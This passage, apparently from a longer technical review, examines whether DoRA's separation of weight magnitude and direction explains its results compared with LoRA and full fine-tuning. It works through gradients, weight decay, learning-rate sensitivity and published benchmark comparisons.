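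### BiDoRA's separate rates and heavy decay

The same problem is easier to see in the GPT-2 experiment with BiDoRA, because Qin and colleagues list separate settings for direction and magnitude. They trained the directions at a learning rate of 0.001 and the magnitudes at 0.0001, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1 for both. This weight decay is a hundred times PyTorch's default and ten times the 0.1 they mostly used for RoBERTa-base, where the two learning rates were equal.

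If their code passes these values to AdamW in the usual way, weight decay alone would shrink each magnitude by about 10% over 1,000 steps at the peak rates. It would shrink A and B by about 63% each, leaving BA at less than 14% of its original size. Weight decay therefore pulls the magnitudes slowly towards zero and the directions strongly back to their pretrained values.

Such settings can change the slope a great deal. For the query matrices, BiDoRA's slope was 4.5 times as steep as DoRA's. Smaller turns alone could account for that, because Delta D grows with the square of the perpendicular part. If Delta M stayed the same, dividing the perpendicular parts by 2.1 would be enough. For the value matrices, where the slope was 1.9 times as steep, reducing them by about 28% would be enough.

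Heavy decay on A and B could easily make the slope steeper. The low learning rate for the magnitudes makes it shallower by reducing the differences in Delta M. Decay on the magnitudes is a further complication because it shortens long columns more than short ones. The net effect is hard to predict, which is another reason not to attribute the steeper slope to learning capacity.

Readers would also need to know DoRA's settings to judge the comparison. Qin and colleagues say they kept the rank, alpha, batch size, sequence length and optimizer consistent across experiments. They don't say whether they did the same for learning rate and weight decay, and they don't give either value for the DoRA, LoRA and full fine-tuning runs in these plots.

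BiDoRA differs from DoRA in two more ways that could affect the slope. It adds a penalty that pushes the columns of the direction matrix towards right angles to each other, which can turn columns for reasons unrelated to the task. In its last phase, it also freezes the magnitudes while the directions continue to train. If the lengths in the plots are the trained magnitudes, all checkpoints from that phase have the same Delta M for a given layer, however much Delta D changes. Qin and colleagues do not say which phase their checkpoints came from.

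They ran DoRA with weight decays of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on three language-understanding tasks to see whether decay reduces overfitting, but they reported only the task scores. Measuring Delta M and Delta D on those runs would have shown whether decay changes the slope.

### What happens in the long run

In much longer training, the learning rate and weight decay can determine the length of a weight vector almost regardless of its initial length. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) studied this in *Rotational Equilibrium*. Updates perpendicular to the vector lengthen it and weight decay shortens it, until the two effects balance. After that, the vector keeps turning at a steady average speed while its length stays roughly constant.

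A simplified calculation for AdamW gives the balance point. Suppose a vector has C entries and length L, and each step moves every entry by about η in a direction perpendicular to the vector and unrelated to earlier steps. The step has length η√C, so it lengthens the vector by about η²C/(2L). Decay shortens it by ηλL. Setting the two equal gives

L = √(ηC/(2λ))

angle turned per step = √(2ηλ), in radians

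A higher learning rate makes the vector longer and turns it faster. Stronger weight decay makes it shorter and also turns it faster, because a step of the same size turns a shorter vector further. The formulas for the vector's length and turning speed include no term that describes the task.

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, getting most of the way to equilibrium takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps. For full fine-tuning on VL-BART with a decay of 0.01, this is 500,000 steps at the peak learning rate. The run had 88,000 steps, most of them below the peak rate, which is equivalent to only 44,000 steps at that rate. It would therefore have ended long before equilibrium, so the equilibrium formulas can't be used to predict its final lengths or angles.

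The direction of the drift does carry over. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01, the balance length for a column with 768 entries is about 2. Longer columns start to shrink and shorter ones start to grow. Raising the weight decay to 0.1 lowers the balance length to 0.6, so a column of length 1 would shrink instead of growing. Even a short run can therefore show growth or shrinkage because its settings differ from those of pretraining. The calculation is only approximate for query matrices, where the gradient can also act along the column.

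LoRA's merged columns have no such balance, because weight decay never acts on W0. A and B themselves can approach a balance, and with BiDoRA's learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the time scale is only 500 steps. In DoRA, each entry of m is a single number, so it has no perpendicular direction to move in and no automatic lengthening to offset decay. Only the gradient can keep decay from shrinking it.

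### The missing sweep

An experiment to separate these explanations would use one pretrained model and one dataset, and vary the settings one at a time:

- the method: full fine-tuning, DoRA, and LoRA at several ranks up to full rank
- the learning rate, over a range wide enough for the methods' values of Delta D to overlap
- the weight decay: zero and a usual value, with m both exempt and not exempt in DoRA
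- the random seed, with at least three runs per setting

Testing the effect of training length takes no extra runs, because experimenters can use checkpoints from the same run. For every column, they should record the signed parallel and perpendicular parts of the weight change, along with Delta M and Delta D. They could then compare the methods across layers at checkpoints where the columns have turned by the same angle.

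If low rank causes LoRA's positive trend, the trend should weaken as the rank rises, at every learning rate. If update size is the cause, the trend's sign should depend on Delta D, whatever the method. If weight decay is the cause, the negative trend under full fine-tuning should disappear when decay is zero. The causes may also combine, so the sweep has to vary them separately.

None of the papers that measured the pattern includes a sweep of learning rate, weight decay and training length. Thinking Machines varied the learning rate widely for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but compared how well the models learned rather than how the columns of their weight matrices changed.

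Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. According to *VL-Adapter*, one image-text run on BART-base takes about 20 hours on a single graphics card. Testing three methods with four learning rates, two levels of weight decay and three seeds would take 72 runs, or about 1,440 hours. Just two full fine-tuning runs at the original learning rate, one with weight decay at 0 and the other at 0.01, would already be informative and would take less than two days on one card.

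## What does DoRA's reparametrization change during training?

DoRA makes several changes to LoRA at once, which the proposed sweep would treat as a single method. It adds a trained length for every column, stores that length in the units of the weights, normalizes W0 + BA, and, in most software, ignores the normalization when calculating gradients. Liu and colleagues credit DoRA's gains to learning magnitude and direction separately. Examining DoRA's update and gradients gives a more specific explanation and shows which part of the claim about LoRA's coupling is right.

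### DoRA's update has two parts

Let v be a column of W0 + BA. DoRA multiplies v by the single number m/||v||. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds these numbers, one per column, then

W = (W0 + BA) D

and subtracting the pretrained matrix gives the total update:

W − W0 = W0(D − I) + BAD

where I is the identity matrix. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating and Rotating*, use this form to explain why DoRA works. The second term has rank r at most, because rescaling columns can't raise a matrix's rank. The first term rescales the pretrained columns. If those columns are linearly independent, its rank is the number of columns whose scaling factor differs from 1. In a 768 by 768 matrix, DoRA at rank 8 can therefore produce an update of rank 768.

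DoRA's weight update can have a high rank even though DoRA adds little freedom to LoRA. According to the formulas in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, LoRA at rank 8 can change a 768 × 768 matrix in 12,224 independent ways, and DoRA normally adds only 768 more.

### What a low-rank update cannot do

DoRA can easily rescale every column without changing its direction, whether by one shared factor or a different factor for each column, but a low-rank LoRA update generally can't, as in the earlier 2 by 2 example. Suppose the 768 columns of W0 are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and a task requires making every column 5% longer.

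LoRA can still make every column 5% longer if the columns can also change direction. Each column of BA must lie in the space spanned by the r columns of B, while the pretrained columns lie mostly outside that space. The next table gives the smallest change in direction that allows the 5% increase, assuming that all pretrained columns overlap equally with the space.

| Rank | Smallest turn for 5% more length | Resulting Delta D |
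|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 degrees | 0.038 |
| 8 | 12.8 degrees | 0.025 |
| 128 | 5.5 degrees | 0.005 |
| 384 | 2.7 degrees | 0.001 |
| 768 | 0 degrees | 0 |

The claim that LoRA couples magnitude and direction is partly right, because a low-rank update can't rescale all columns freely. If it has to lengthen them anyway, it must also change their direction. At rank 1, nearly all of the extra length arises because adding a perpendicular change to a column always lengthens it.

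The limit is much weaker at rank 128, which the DoRA run on VL-BART used. A turn of 5.5 degrees is small compared with the 26 to 33 degrees that LoRA's columns turned in that experiment. Real pretrained columns are also not at right angles to each other, and where they are similar, a low-rank update can rescale many of them with even less turning.

LoRA also has difficulty turning columns without lengthening them. The update to each column needs a component pointing backward along that column, and doing this for all columns at once generally takes more than rank r. DoRA's normalization supplies this component. If BA's change to a column is perpendicular to it and m keeps its starting value, the scaling factor equals the cosine c between the old and new columns. The first term of the update then subtracts a fraction 1 − c of the old column, and this fraction is exactly what the column adds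 to Delta D.

Under the same assumptions, the high-rank term makes up a share (1 − c)/2 of the squared size of the column's update. That share is 8% to 16% for the turns in DoRA's VL-BART plot, and would be about 1% for the smaller turns under full fine-tuning.

In other runs the term W0(D − I) is tiny. In the Qwen2-VL-7B adapter, Zelenin and Zhuravlyova found all 1.77 million scaling factors within about 0.4% of 1. Their code computes the correction to the pretrained weights with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, every factor would have rounded to exactly 1, which would have removed the term. An update can therefore have full rank while almost all of its size is in the low-rank term.

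### The gradients for length and direction

The loss gradient for a set of weights gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps go roughly the opposite way. Let G be the gradient for one column w of the final matrix, and let u = v/||v|| be the column's unit direction, so that w = m u. The product G · u multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.

A small change dm in the length changes w by u dm. The gradient for the length is therefore

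gradient for m = G · u

A small change dv in v changes w by (m/||v||)(dv − (u · dv)u). The subtracted part is the component of dv along the column, which only changes the length of v and so disappears in the normalization. This gives

gradient for v = (m/||v||) (G − (G · u)u)

Liu and colleagues derive the same formulas. In the first, m receives the part of G along the column. In the second, projection removes that part, and BA receives the rest, which is at right angles to the column. Under LoRA, BA receives all of G.

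For the earlier column (3, 4), suppose that −G is (1, −1), and take one full step, ignoring the limits of low rank. An ordinary step gives (4, 3), which still has length 5. With DoRA, m falls from 5 to 4.8, and v moves by (1.12, −0.84) to (4.12, 3.16), so the final column is about (3.81, 2.92), with length 4.8. The part of −G along the column shortens it by 0.2. DoRA keeps this shortening, but in the ordinary step the part of −G perpendicular to the column lengthens it and cancels the shortening.

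The factor m/||v|| is the column's entry in D. Perpendicular steps lengthen v but not w. As v grows, the factor shrinks the gradient, and a step of the same size turns v less. Under plain gradient descent, the turning speed therefore falls with the square of v's length. Adam rescales gradients, which largely undoes the first effect but not the second, so DoRA's columns turn more slowly as BA grows. They still turned further than LoRA's on VL-BART, so something else in the runs, perhaps the larger number of training steps, outweighed this slowing.

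Liu and colleagues argue that the scaling and the projection make training easier by bringing the gradient's covariance matrix closer to the identity. Salimans and Kingma had made this argument for weight normalization. Liu and colleagues don't measure the covariance for DoRA.

The argument also carries over imperfectly, because training adjusts B and A rather than adjusting v directly. A step in B moves every column at once, so the movement of one column includes contributions from the other columns' gradients, which need not be at right angles to that column. BA can still grow or shrink along a column. This doesn't change the column's length in W, because the network divides by ||v|| whenever it computes its outputs, whether or not the gradient is projected.

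### Leaving the norm out of the gradient

The exact gradient for v takes extra memory, so Liu and colleagues also proposed a cheaper version. It still divides by the current length of v when computing outputs, but treats that length as a constant when computing gradients. Programmers call this detaching the norm. The gradient for m stays the same, and the other becomes

gradient for v = (m/||v||) G

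The scaling remains, but the projection is removed. Liu and colleagues compared the versions with and without the projection on LLaMA-7B, using commonsense questions, and on VL-BART, using the image-text tasks.

| Model | Gradient | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Exact | 37.3 GB | 78.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | Norm detached | 28.2 GB | 78.1 |
| VL-BART | Exact | 23.4 GB | 77.3 |
| VL-BART | Norm detached | 20.5 GB | 77.4 |

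The change reduced memory use by 24.4% on LLaMA-7B and 12.4% on VL-BART. With only one run per setting, a difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues used the detached version in all their later experiments, and Hugging Face's library uses it too. So most published DoRA results come from a method without the projection. The plots of Delta M and Delta D appear earlier in the paper, so the DoRA run plotted there may have used either version.

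This complicates the claim that BA learns only direction. BA still doesn't affect the column lengths of W, which m sets, but the part of G along the column now goes to both m and BA. In the example, BA receives the whole push (1, −1), so v becomes (4, 3). With m at 4.8, the final column is (3.84, 2.88), which is close to the result of exact DoRA, though BA received the same gradient as under LoRA.

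In the Qwen2-VL-7B adapter, all the scaling factors are within about 0.4% of 1. With the norm detached, the gradient for BA would therefore differ from LoRA's at the same weights by at most about 0.4%. This suggests that DoRA can amount to LoRA with a small trained correction to the length of each weight vector.

The projection also explains little of DoRA's advantage in the original experiments. On LLaMA-7B, removing it lowered the score by at most 0.2 points, while DoRA beat LoRA by more than three points.

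### Can the detached step raise the loss?

According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, the detached step no longer follows the gradient of any loss, so it may not reduce the loss no matter how small it is. This is because all columns share B.

In one example, a rank-1 adapter is applied to a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with B at zero and A = (3, 3). The loss would fall if the first column moved in the direction (−2, 0), which only shortens it, and if the second moved in the direction (1, 0), which turns it to the right. BA can't affect the first column's length, so B should move right to turn the second column. But the detached gradient adds the two directions, and the first is larger, so B moves left. Normalization cancels the effect on the first column, but the second column turns left instead of right.

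With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate η, turning the second column raises the loss by 9η. Decreasing m for the first column in the same step lowers the loss by only 4η, so the loss rises overall.

The objection is correct, but the example needs unusually large entries in A. With the usual random starting values, a rank of 128, 768 columns and alpha equal to the rank, any increase in loss from updating B in the first step is at most about a sixth of the decrease from updating m, so a small enough first step of plain gradient descent can't raise the loss. This bound doesn't cover later steps or AdamW. AdamW's momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, can raise the loss even with exact gradients, so it's unclear how much the problem matters in practice.

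### Singular-value entropy

Chang and colleagues propose that DoRA does better than LoRA because its updates are spread over more directions. They measure this with singular-value entropy. If the update has singular values s_1, s_2 and so on, let p_i be the square of s_i divided by the sum of all the squares. The entropy is

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + ...)

The entropy of the update's singular values is zero if only one is nonzero, and largest if all are equal. For LoRA at rank 8, it can't exceed log 8, or 2.08. For a full-rank 768 by 768 matrix, the maximum is log 768, or 6.64.

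Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DeBERTaV3-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Full fine-tuning consistently had the highest entropy across the layers, with DoRA slightly lower and LoRA well below both. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, did not reliably separate the methods. It varied greatly between layers under full fine-tuning and was low for both LoRA and DoRA.

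The measurement supports a real difference in the shape of the updates, but the argument that this difference causes DoRA's gains is much weaker. Chang and colleagues prove that DoRA's entropy is higher than LoRA's, but they assume that both updates have the same largest singular value and that DoRA spreads the same remaining squared size over more directions. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption, and the proof doesn't show that training produces such an update. They also cite an inequality by Weyl to show that DoRA's extra singular values are nonzero, but the inequality only gives an upper limit for them.

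Entropy can also rise without any learning, since random noise has very high entropy. Suppose a rank-8 update has eight equal singular values, and we move some of its squared size evenly into the other 760 directions. Moving 1% raises the entropy from 2.08 to 2.18, and moving 10% raises it to 2.86. DoRA's normalization can put that much into the high-rank term when columns turn as far as they did on VL-BART, even if m never changes. So the higher entropy could be a by-product of turning columns while holding their lengths fixed.

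A more informative test by Chang and colleagues removes the normalization. Their method Pre-Diag trains

W = W0 D + BA

where the entries of D are ordinary trained numbers. Pre-Diag can reach the same matrices as DoRA as long as no scaling factor is zero, because BAD in DoRA's formula is just another matrix of rank at most r. The two therefore differ only in how they train. On GLUE the averages were 88.57 for LoRA, 88.84 for DoRA and 88.98 for Pre-Diag, each the best of three learning rates with three random seeds per rate. On this benchmark, trained scaling factors without normalization were enough to match DoRA.

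But the differences are small. Pre-Diag's lead over DoRA comes mainly from one task, where it scored 1.29 points higher, although DoRA scored 0.98 points higher on another. When Chang and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions at rank 4, Pre-Diag scored 74.27, below LoRA at 75.00 and DoRA at 75.15. Extra rank doesn't guarantee better results for DoRA either. On GPT-2 Large, *GAIN* (2026) found that DoRA did practically no better than LoRA on the new data and caused slightly more forgetting of the old.

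### Making the normalization less strict

In *DoRAN* (2026), Diep, Dang and colleagues identify a different weakness. They argue that DoRA's strict normalization can make training unstable and throws away useful gradient information. Their remedy adds a trained positive number tau to the denominator:

W = m (W0 + BA)/(||W0 + BA|| + tau)

Tau is called noise, although it isn't random. With tau, the exact gradient for v has two parts. The part of G at right angles to the column is multiplied by m/(||v|| + tau), and the part along the column is multiplied by the same factor times tau/(||v|| + tau). If tau is zero, the second part vanishes, as in DoRA. If tau equals the length of v, the part along the column is scaled half as much as the part at right angles. If tau is very large, W is approximately (m/tau)(W0 + BA), which is LoRA with a trained scaling factor. Training can therefore move the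 layer between strict normalization and linear scaling. At intermediate values of tau, m is no longer the column's length, and BA affects the length as well as the direction.

The full DoRAN method also generates A and B with small neural networks, but Diep and colleagues tested tau on its own. On VTAB-1K, a set of 19 image-classification tasks, adding tau raised average accuracy from 72.8% to 73.3%. They took the DoRA figures for these tasks from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of that gain. On commonsense questions, tau raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 74.94% to 76.85%, but LLaMA-13B's only from 80.05% to 80.27%.

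Diep and colleagues attribute the instability partly to gradients that grow without limit as the length of v approaches zero. For this to happen, BA would have to cancel a pretrained column almost completely while m stays large, which would make m/||v|| huge. In the finished Qwen2-VL-7B adapter, m/||v|| was within 0.4% of 1 throughout. Such cancellation may happen in other runs, but it seems unlikely to explain a general improvement.

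Their second explanation has a firmer mathematical basis. Because DoRA ignores the length of v, different low-rank products can sometimes give the same or nearly the same result. In a simplified model of attention, Diep and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to recover the true low-rank matrices therefore grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Adding tau and sharing the low-rank matrices between queries and values reduces this to polynomial growth. However, the proof doesn't separate the effect of tau from that of sharing, and fine-tuning requires accurate outputs, not the recovery of one particular A and B.

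Their analysis of the gradient also assumes the exact version of DoRA. With the norm detached, the whole gradient along the column already reaches BA, so tau has nothing to restore. Tau could still help by changing the outputs and the size of the gradients.

These explanations point to different causes, but their experiments all loosen the separation of length and direction. Detaching the norm removes the projection, Pre-Diag removes the normalization, and tau relaxes it. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved in most of the comparisons, so strict separation doesn't look essential to DoRA's performance.

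### An experiment with four versions

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proposes an experiment to distinguish between the remaining possibilities. It compares four methods that can produce the same matrices. All four start from the same weights and use AdamW with the same learning rate, weight decay and data order. The experiment uses one scaling factor per output, as standard software does, but would work equally well with one per column.

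| Version | What training adjusts besides A and B | Normalizes W0 + BA? | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with gains | A factor per column, starting at 1 | No | Exact |
| LoRA with gains in DoRA's units | A length per column, starting at the pretrained length | No | Exact |
| Exact DoRA | The same lengths | Yes | Exact |
| Detached DoRA | The same lengths | Yes | Norm treated as constant |

The first two versions differ only in the units of the trained number, but under AdamW those units affect how much each column's length changes. Suppose AdamW changes each trained number by 0.001. A gain that goes from 1 to 1.001 makes any column 0.1% longer. In DoRA's units, the same step lengthens a column of length 5 by 0.02% and a column of length 0.5 by 0.2%. AdamW therefore tends to change column lengths by equal percentages when it trains gains, and by equal absolute amounts in DoRA's units.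 Since Delta M averages absolute changes, layers with long columns would tend to have a larger Delta M with gains than in DoRA's units. The choice of units alone could change the correlation between Delta M and Delta D.

Comparing exact DoRA with the version of LoRA that has gains in DoRA's units tests the combined effect of the normalization and its projected gradient. Comparing the two DoRA versions tests the effect of detaching the norm. All four versions train scaling factors, so measuring what these add would require a fifth run with ordinary LoRA.

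If the proposal is right, LoRA with gains in DoRA's units will match detached DoRA. If this version of LoRA stayed clearly behind, normalization would have a benefit beyond the extra scaling factors and their units. Using one learning rate for every version weakens this test, because the best rate for the lengths may differ between versions. A small learning-rate sweep for each version would guard against this.

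As of October 2026, no one had run the four-way comparison on real models. The only published comparison, by Liu and colleagues, covers the exact and detached versions of DoRA and found a gap of 0.2 points. Those scores don't show how the weights changed. Recording Delta M and Delta D in all four versions and in ordinary LoRA would show at which step LoRA's positive trend disappears.

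## Does a pattern closer to full fine-tuning go with better results?

Liu and colleagues took a negative slope between Delta D and Delta M as a sign of greater learning capacity. If they were right, DoRA should do better than LoRA and about as well as full fine-tuning. Their own benchmark results mostly agreed, but later studies that tuned the learning rate separately for each method found much smaller differences.

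### The original results

Liu and colleagues reported both the trends and the scores only for VL-BART. The scores below are averages over the four image-text tasks.

| Method | Correlation, query matrices | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −0.62 | 77.3 |
| DoRA | −0.31 | 77.4 |
| LoRA | +0.83 | 76.5 |

The two methods with negative trends did better, as predicted, but by less than one point. Across the three methods, the correlation between trend and score is −0.95, but three pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. In addition, the scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA come from Sung and colleagues, so they may not be from the runs in the plots.

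The average also doesn't show that the ranking changes by task. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on captioning (115.3 against 112.0 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions) but lower on the other three tasks. The same weights produced all four of a method's scores, so a single slope per method can't explain both results.

DoRA's gains were larger on language models. After fine-tuning on commonsense questions, LLaMA-7B averaged 78.4% with DoRA and 74.7% with LoRA, and LLaMA3-8B averaged 85.2% with DoRA and 80.8% with LoRA. Liu and colleagues reported neither slopes nor full fine-tuning results for these models, so the gains don't show that DoRA was closer to full fine-tuning.

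The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that follows instructions about images, fit the theory less well. Full fine-tuning averaged 66.5, LoRA 66.9 and DoRA 67.6. Liu and colleagues suggested that full fine-tuning may have overfitted, and that DoRA has less to gain when full fine-tuning does worse than LoRA. Even if so, DoRA still beat both. If it had simply moved from LoRA's behaviour towards that of full fine-tuning, it should have scored lower than LoRA.

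### LoRA's failure at rank 8

The largest gaps in the DoRA paper come from a comparison of ranks on LLaMA-7B, again using commonsense questions.

| Rank | LoRA average | DoRA average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39.5% | 61.9% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 78.0% |
| 16 | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| 32 | 74.7% | 78.4% |
| 64 | 65.8% | 76.8% |

At rank 8, DoRA leads LoRA by 37 points. LoRA scored below chance on some tasks, which suggests that something other than a lack of capacity explains its poor results at low rank. At rank 8, it got 11.8% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses among four endings to a passage and guessing would give about 25%. At rank 4, it got 2.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

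A model with too little capacity to learn a task should still do about as well as guessing. This model probably scored far lower because many of its answers lacked a label such as "ending2". The benchmark's public scoring code searches the output for such a label and counts an answer without one as wrong. If the labeled answers on HellaSwag were right a quarter of the time, as guesses would be, only 47% of the answers had a label. If they were right more often, the share was even lower.

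The rank 64 results support the same conclusion. LoRA got 78.1% on HellaSwag at rank 32 but only 17.6% at rank 64, while still getting 78.8% on WinoGrande, another task in the set. Doubling the rank can't reduce capacity, so probably either training failed or the model stopped using the expected answer format. DoRA had similar problems at rank 4, where it got 25.4% on HellaSwag and 42.2% on PIQA, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between PIQA's two options.

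Such failures matter in practice, and DoRA had fewer of them with these settings. But they were failures of particular training runs, and other settings might have prevented them.

### Tuning the learning rate for each method

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tested this possibility on a large scale. They first surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants, 46 of which reported results at a fixed learning rate. A paper counted as tuning the rate only if it tried at least three values for the ordinary LoRA baseline. Neither the DoRA paper nor the BiDoRA paper met this standard. But Liu and colleagues did choose DoRA's learning rate from a range of values, so their comparison may have favoured DoRA.

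They then compared LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA. They ran all ten methods on Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B, and five of them, including DoRA, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The tasks were mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and instruction following. They searched over up to 16 learning rates, ranks from 4 to 256 and several batch sizes, though not every combination. Other experiments varied the number of training examples and passes through the data.

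At their best settings, the methods generally scored within one or two points of each other. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128, the best scores of all ten methods fell within 0.84 points of each other. The next table lists the best LoRA and DoRA scores from the detailed results.

| Model and task | Rank | LoRA | DoRA | DoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 8 | 49.05 | 49.07 | +0.02 |
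| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 128 | 49.60 | 49.45 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instructions | 128 | 28.20 | 27.42 | −0.78 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 128 | 20.46 | 20.96 | +0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 8 | 32.94 | 33.62 | +0.68 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 32 | 34.62 | 35.16 | +0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 128 | 35.91 | 36.41 | +0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, programming | 8 | 36.10 | 33.80 | −2.30 |
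| Llama-2-7B, programming | 32 | 37.65 | 37.40 | −0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B, programming | 128 | 37.55 | 38.30 | +0.75 |

DoRA leads in six of the ten rows, but on average it trails by 0.05 points. It may have a small advantage in mathematics on Llama-2-7B, where it leads at all three ranks, but the Llama scores come from single runs. Each figure is also the highest test score in a search, which slightly inflates the results for both methods.

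Some of DoRA's advantage at low rank remains after tuning. On Gemma-3-1B at rank 8, it led LoRA by 1.1 points in mathematics and 0.95 in programming. The DoRA paper also reported a lead over LoRA, but one of 37 points. On commonsense questions, with Gemma-3-1B at rank 4, all ten methods peaked at about 37%.

A comparison at a single learning rate could have shown a large lead for either DoRA or LoRA. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128, DoRA scored 36.8% and LoRA 21.5% at a learning rate of 0.000002. On mathematics with Llama-2-7B at the same rank, LoRA scored 27.4% and DoRA 1.3% at a learning rate of 0.00063 and a batch size of 16. Both leads nearly disappear when each method uses its best learning rate.

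In other settings, DoRA and LoRA score nearly the same at every learning rate tested. On mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64, both methods' scores ranged from about 0% to 21% across twelve learning rates, but they were within 0.4 points of each other at each rate. One would expect this if DoRA amounted to LoRA with a small correction to the lengths, as it seemed to in the Qwen2-VL-7B adapter.

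Lee and colleagues also found that the best learning rate falls as the rank rises. For LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, it was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256. They suggest that this is partly why accuracy doesn't rise steadily with rank in the DoRA paper. With tuning, LoRA's mathematics score on Llama-2-7B did rise steadily, from 32.9% at rank 8 to 35.9% at rank 128.

However, the learning rate may not fully explain LoRA's failure at rank 8. If the best rate falls evenly with each doubling of the rank, it is only about 1.8 times higher at rank 8 than at rank 32. That difference seems too small to reduce accuracy from 74.7% to 40.7%. An unlucky random seed might also have contributed, and repeat runs on LLaMA-7B could test this.

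A second large comparison, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It tested 20 variants on 22 tasks in language generation, language understanding and image classification, with over 3,000 experiments in total. The methods were more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and LoRA with suitable settings matched or beat most of the variants. These results don't rule out a real advantage for a particular variant on some tasks.

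### Is DoRA more sensitive to the learning rate?

Methods with equal best scores can still differ in how easy they are to tune. In *CERA*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems at four learning rates and three ranks, then tested it on 500 algebra problems from a competition-level benchmark. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Rank | Method | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
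|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | LoRA | 12.6 | 21.6 | 18.2 | 15.0 |
| 64 | DoRA | 9.8 | 19.8 | 18.6 | 7.2 |
| 128 | LoRA | 13.4 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 13.4 |
| 128 | DoRA | 11.2 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| 512 | LoRA | 14.4 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| 512 | DoRA | 12.6 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 17.6 |

Chen concludes that DoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than LoRA. LoRA does best at a learning rate of 0.0003 at every rank, while DoRA's best learning rate rises from 0.0003 at rank 64 to 0.001 at rank 512. At rank 128, LoRA leads by 4.8 points with a learning rate of 0.0003, and DoRA leads by 4.2 points with 0.0005.

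DoRA's best learning rate moves in the opposite direction from the trend Lee and colleagues found. One possible reason is that they raised alpha along with the rank, while Chen kept it at 32. In Chen's setup, alpha/r at rank 512 is therefore an eighth of its value at rank 64, and a higher learning rate can partly make up for this. That doesn't explain why LoRA's best learning rate stays the same.

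The evidence for greater sensitivity is fairly weak. Each cell appears to come from a single run, and at rank 512 DoRA's scores vary less than LoRA's. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods' scores vary by similar amounts.

The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, also hardly differs. On held-out examples from the training collection, it is about 1.9 to 2.0, and LoRA and DoRA differ by at most 0.017 in all twelve settings. At rank 64 and the highest rate, DoRA solved less than half as many problems as LoRA, yet it fitted the data just as well, with a slightly better perplexity (1.952 against 1.956).

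### Forgetting

Accuracy on a new task also doesn't measure what a model has lost. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced GAIN, a method that only rescales existing weights. They adapted GPT-2 Large to eight kinds of text, one after another. With rank-8 LoRA, perplexity on the earlier kinds rose by an average of 11.9% over three seeds. DoRA and every other method they tested that adds an update to the weights also made predictions on the earlier kinds worse.

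Yao and colleagues also compared the ten leading singular directions of the weight matrices before and after training. The overlap, which is 1 if the directions span the same space, was at most 0.56 for LoRA and DoRA but at least 0.88 for GAIN and its variant. By this measure, DoRA's weight changes resemble LoRA's, and training the magnitudes did not keep DoRA's leading directions close to the pretrained ones.

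### A rank sweep in reinforcement learning

The largest difference between the two methods comes from *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026), which reports training Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 5,399 hard mathematics problems. The model generates eight answers to each problem, and training favours those that earn more reward than the average for the eight. The table shows accuracy for one random seed.

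| Rank | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | not run |
| 4 | 79.3% | not run |
| 8 | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| 16 | 76.2% | 84.0% |
| 32 | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | not run |
| 256 | 2.3% | not run |

Between ranks 16 and 64, where Kazakov and Javat ran both methods, DoRA lost 9.0 points and LoRA lost 3.1. They contrast DoRA's graceful decline with LoRA's collapse, but LoRA collapsed only at ranks where they did not run DoRA. DoRA might well avoid a collapse at rank 128, but this experiment can't show that.

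Larger batches don't fill the gap. Doubling the batch size from 64 to 128 halved the number of training steps, and LoRA at rank 64 fell to 8.7%. This test included DoRA only at rank 16, where it scored 67.6%, close to LoRA's 64.0% at rank 8. With a batch size of 256, DoRA at rank 16 fell to 22.5% and LoRA at rank 8 to 20.3%.

DoRA's lead in the table also depends on the seed. Three seeds at rank 16 gave DoRA 84.0%, 76.6% and 62.5%, and the table shows the best of these. The spread of more than 21 points is over twice the decline from rank 16 to rank 64. The evidence for LoRA's collapse is stronger, because a second seed reproduced both the collapse at rank 256 and the drop at rank 64 with larger batches.

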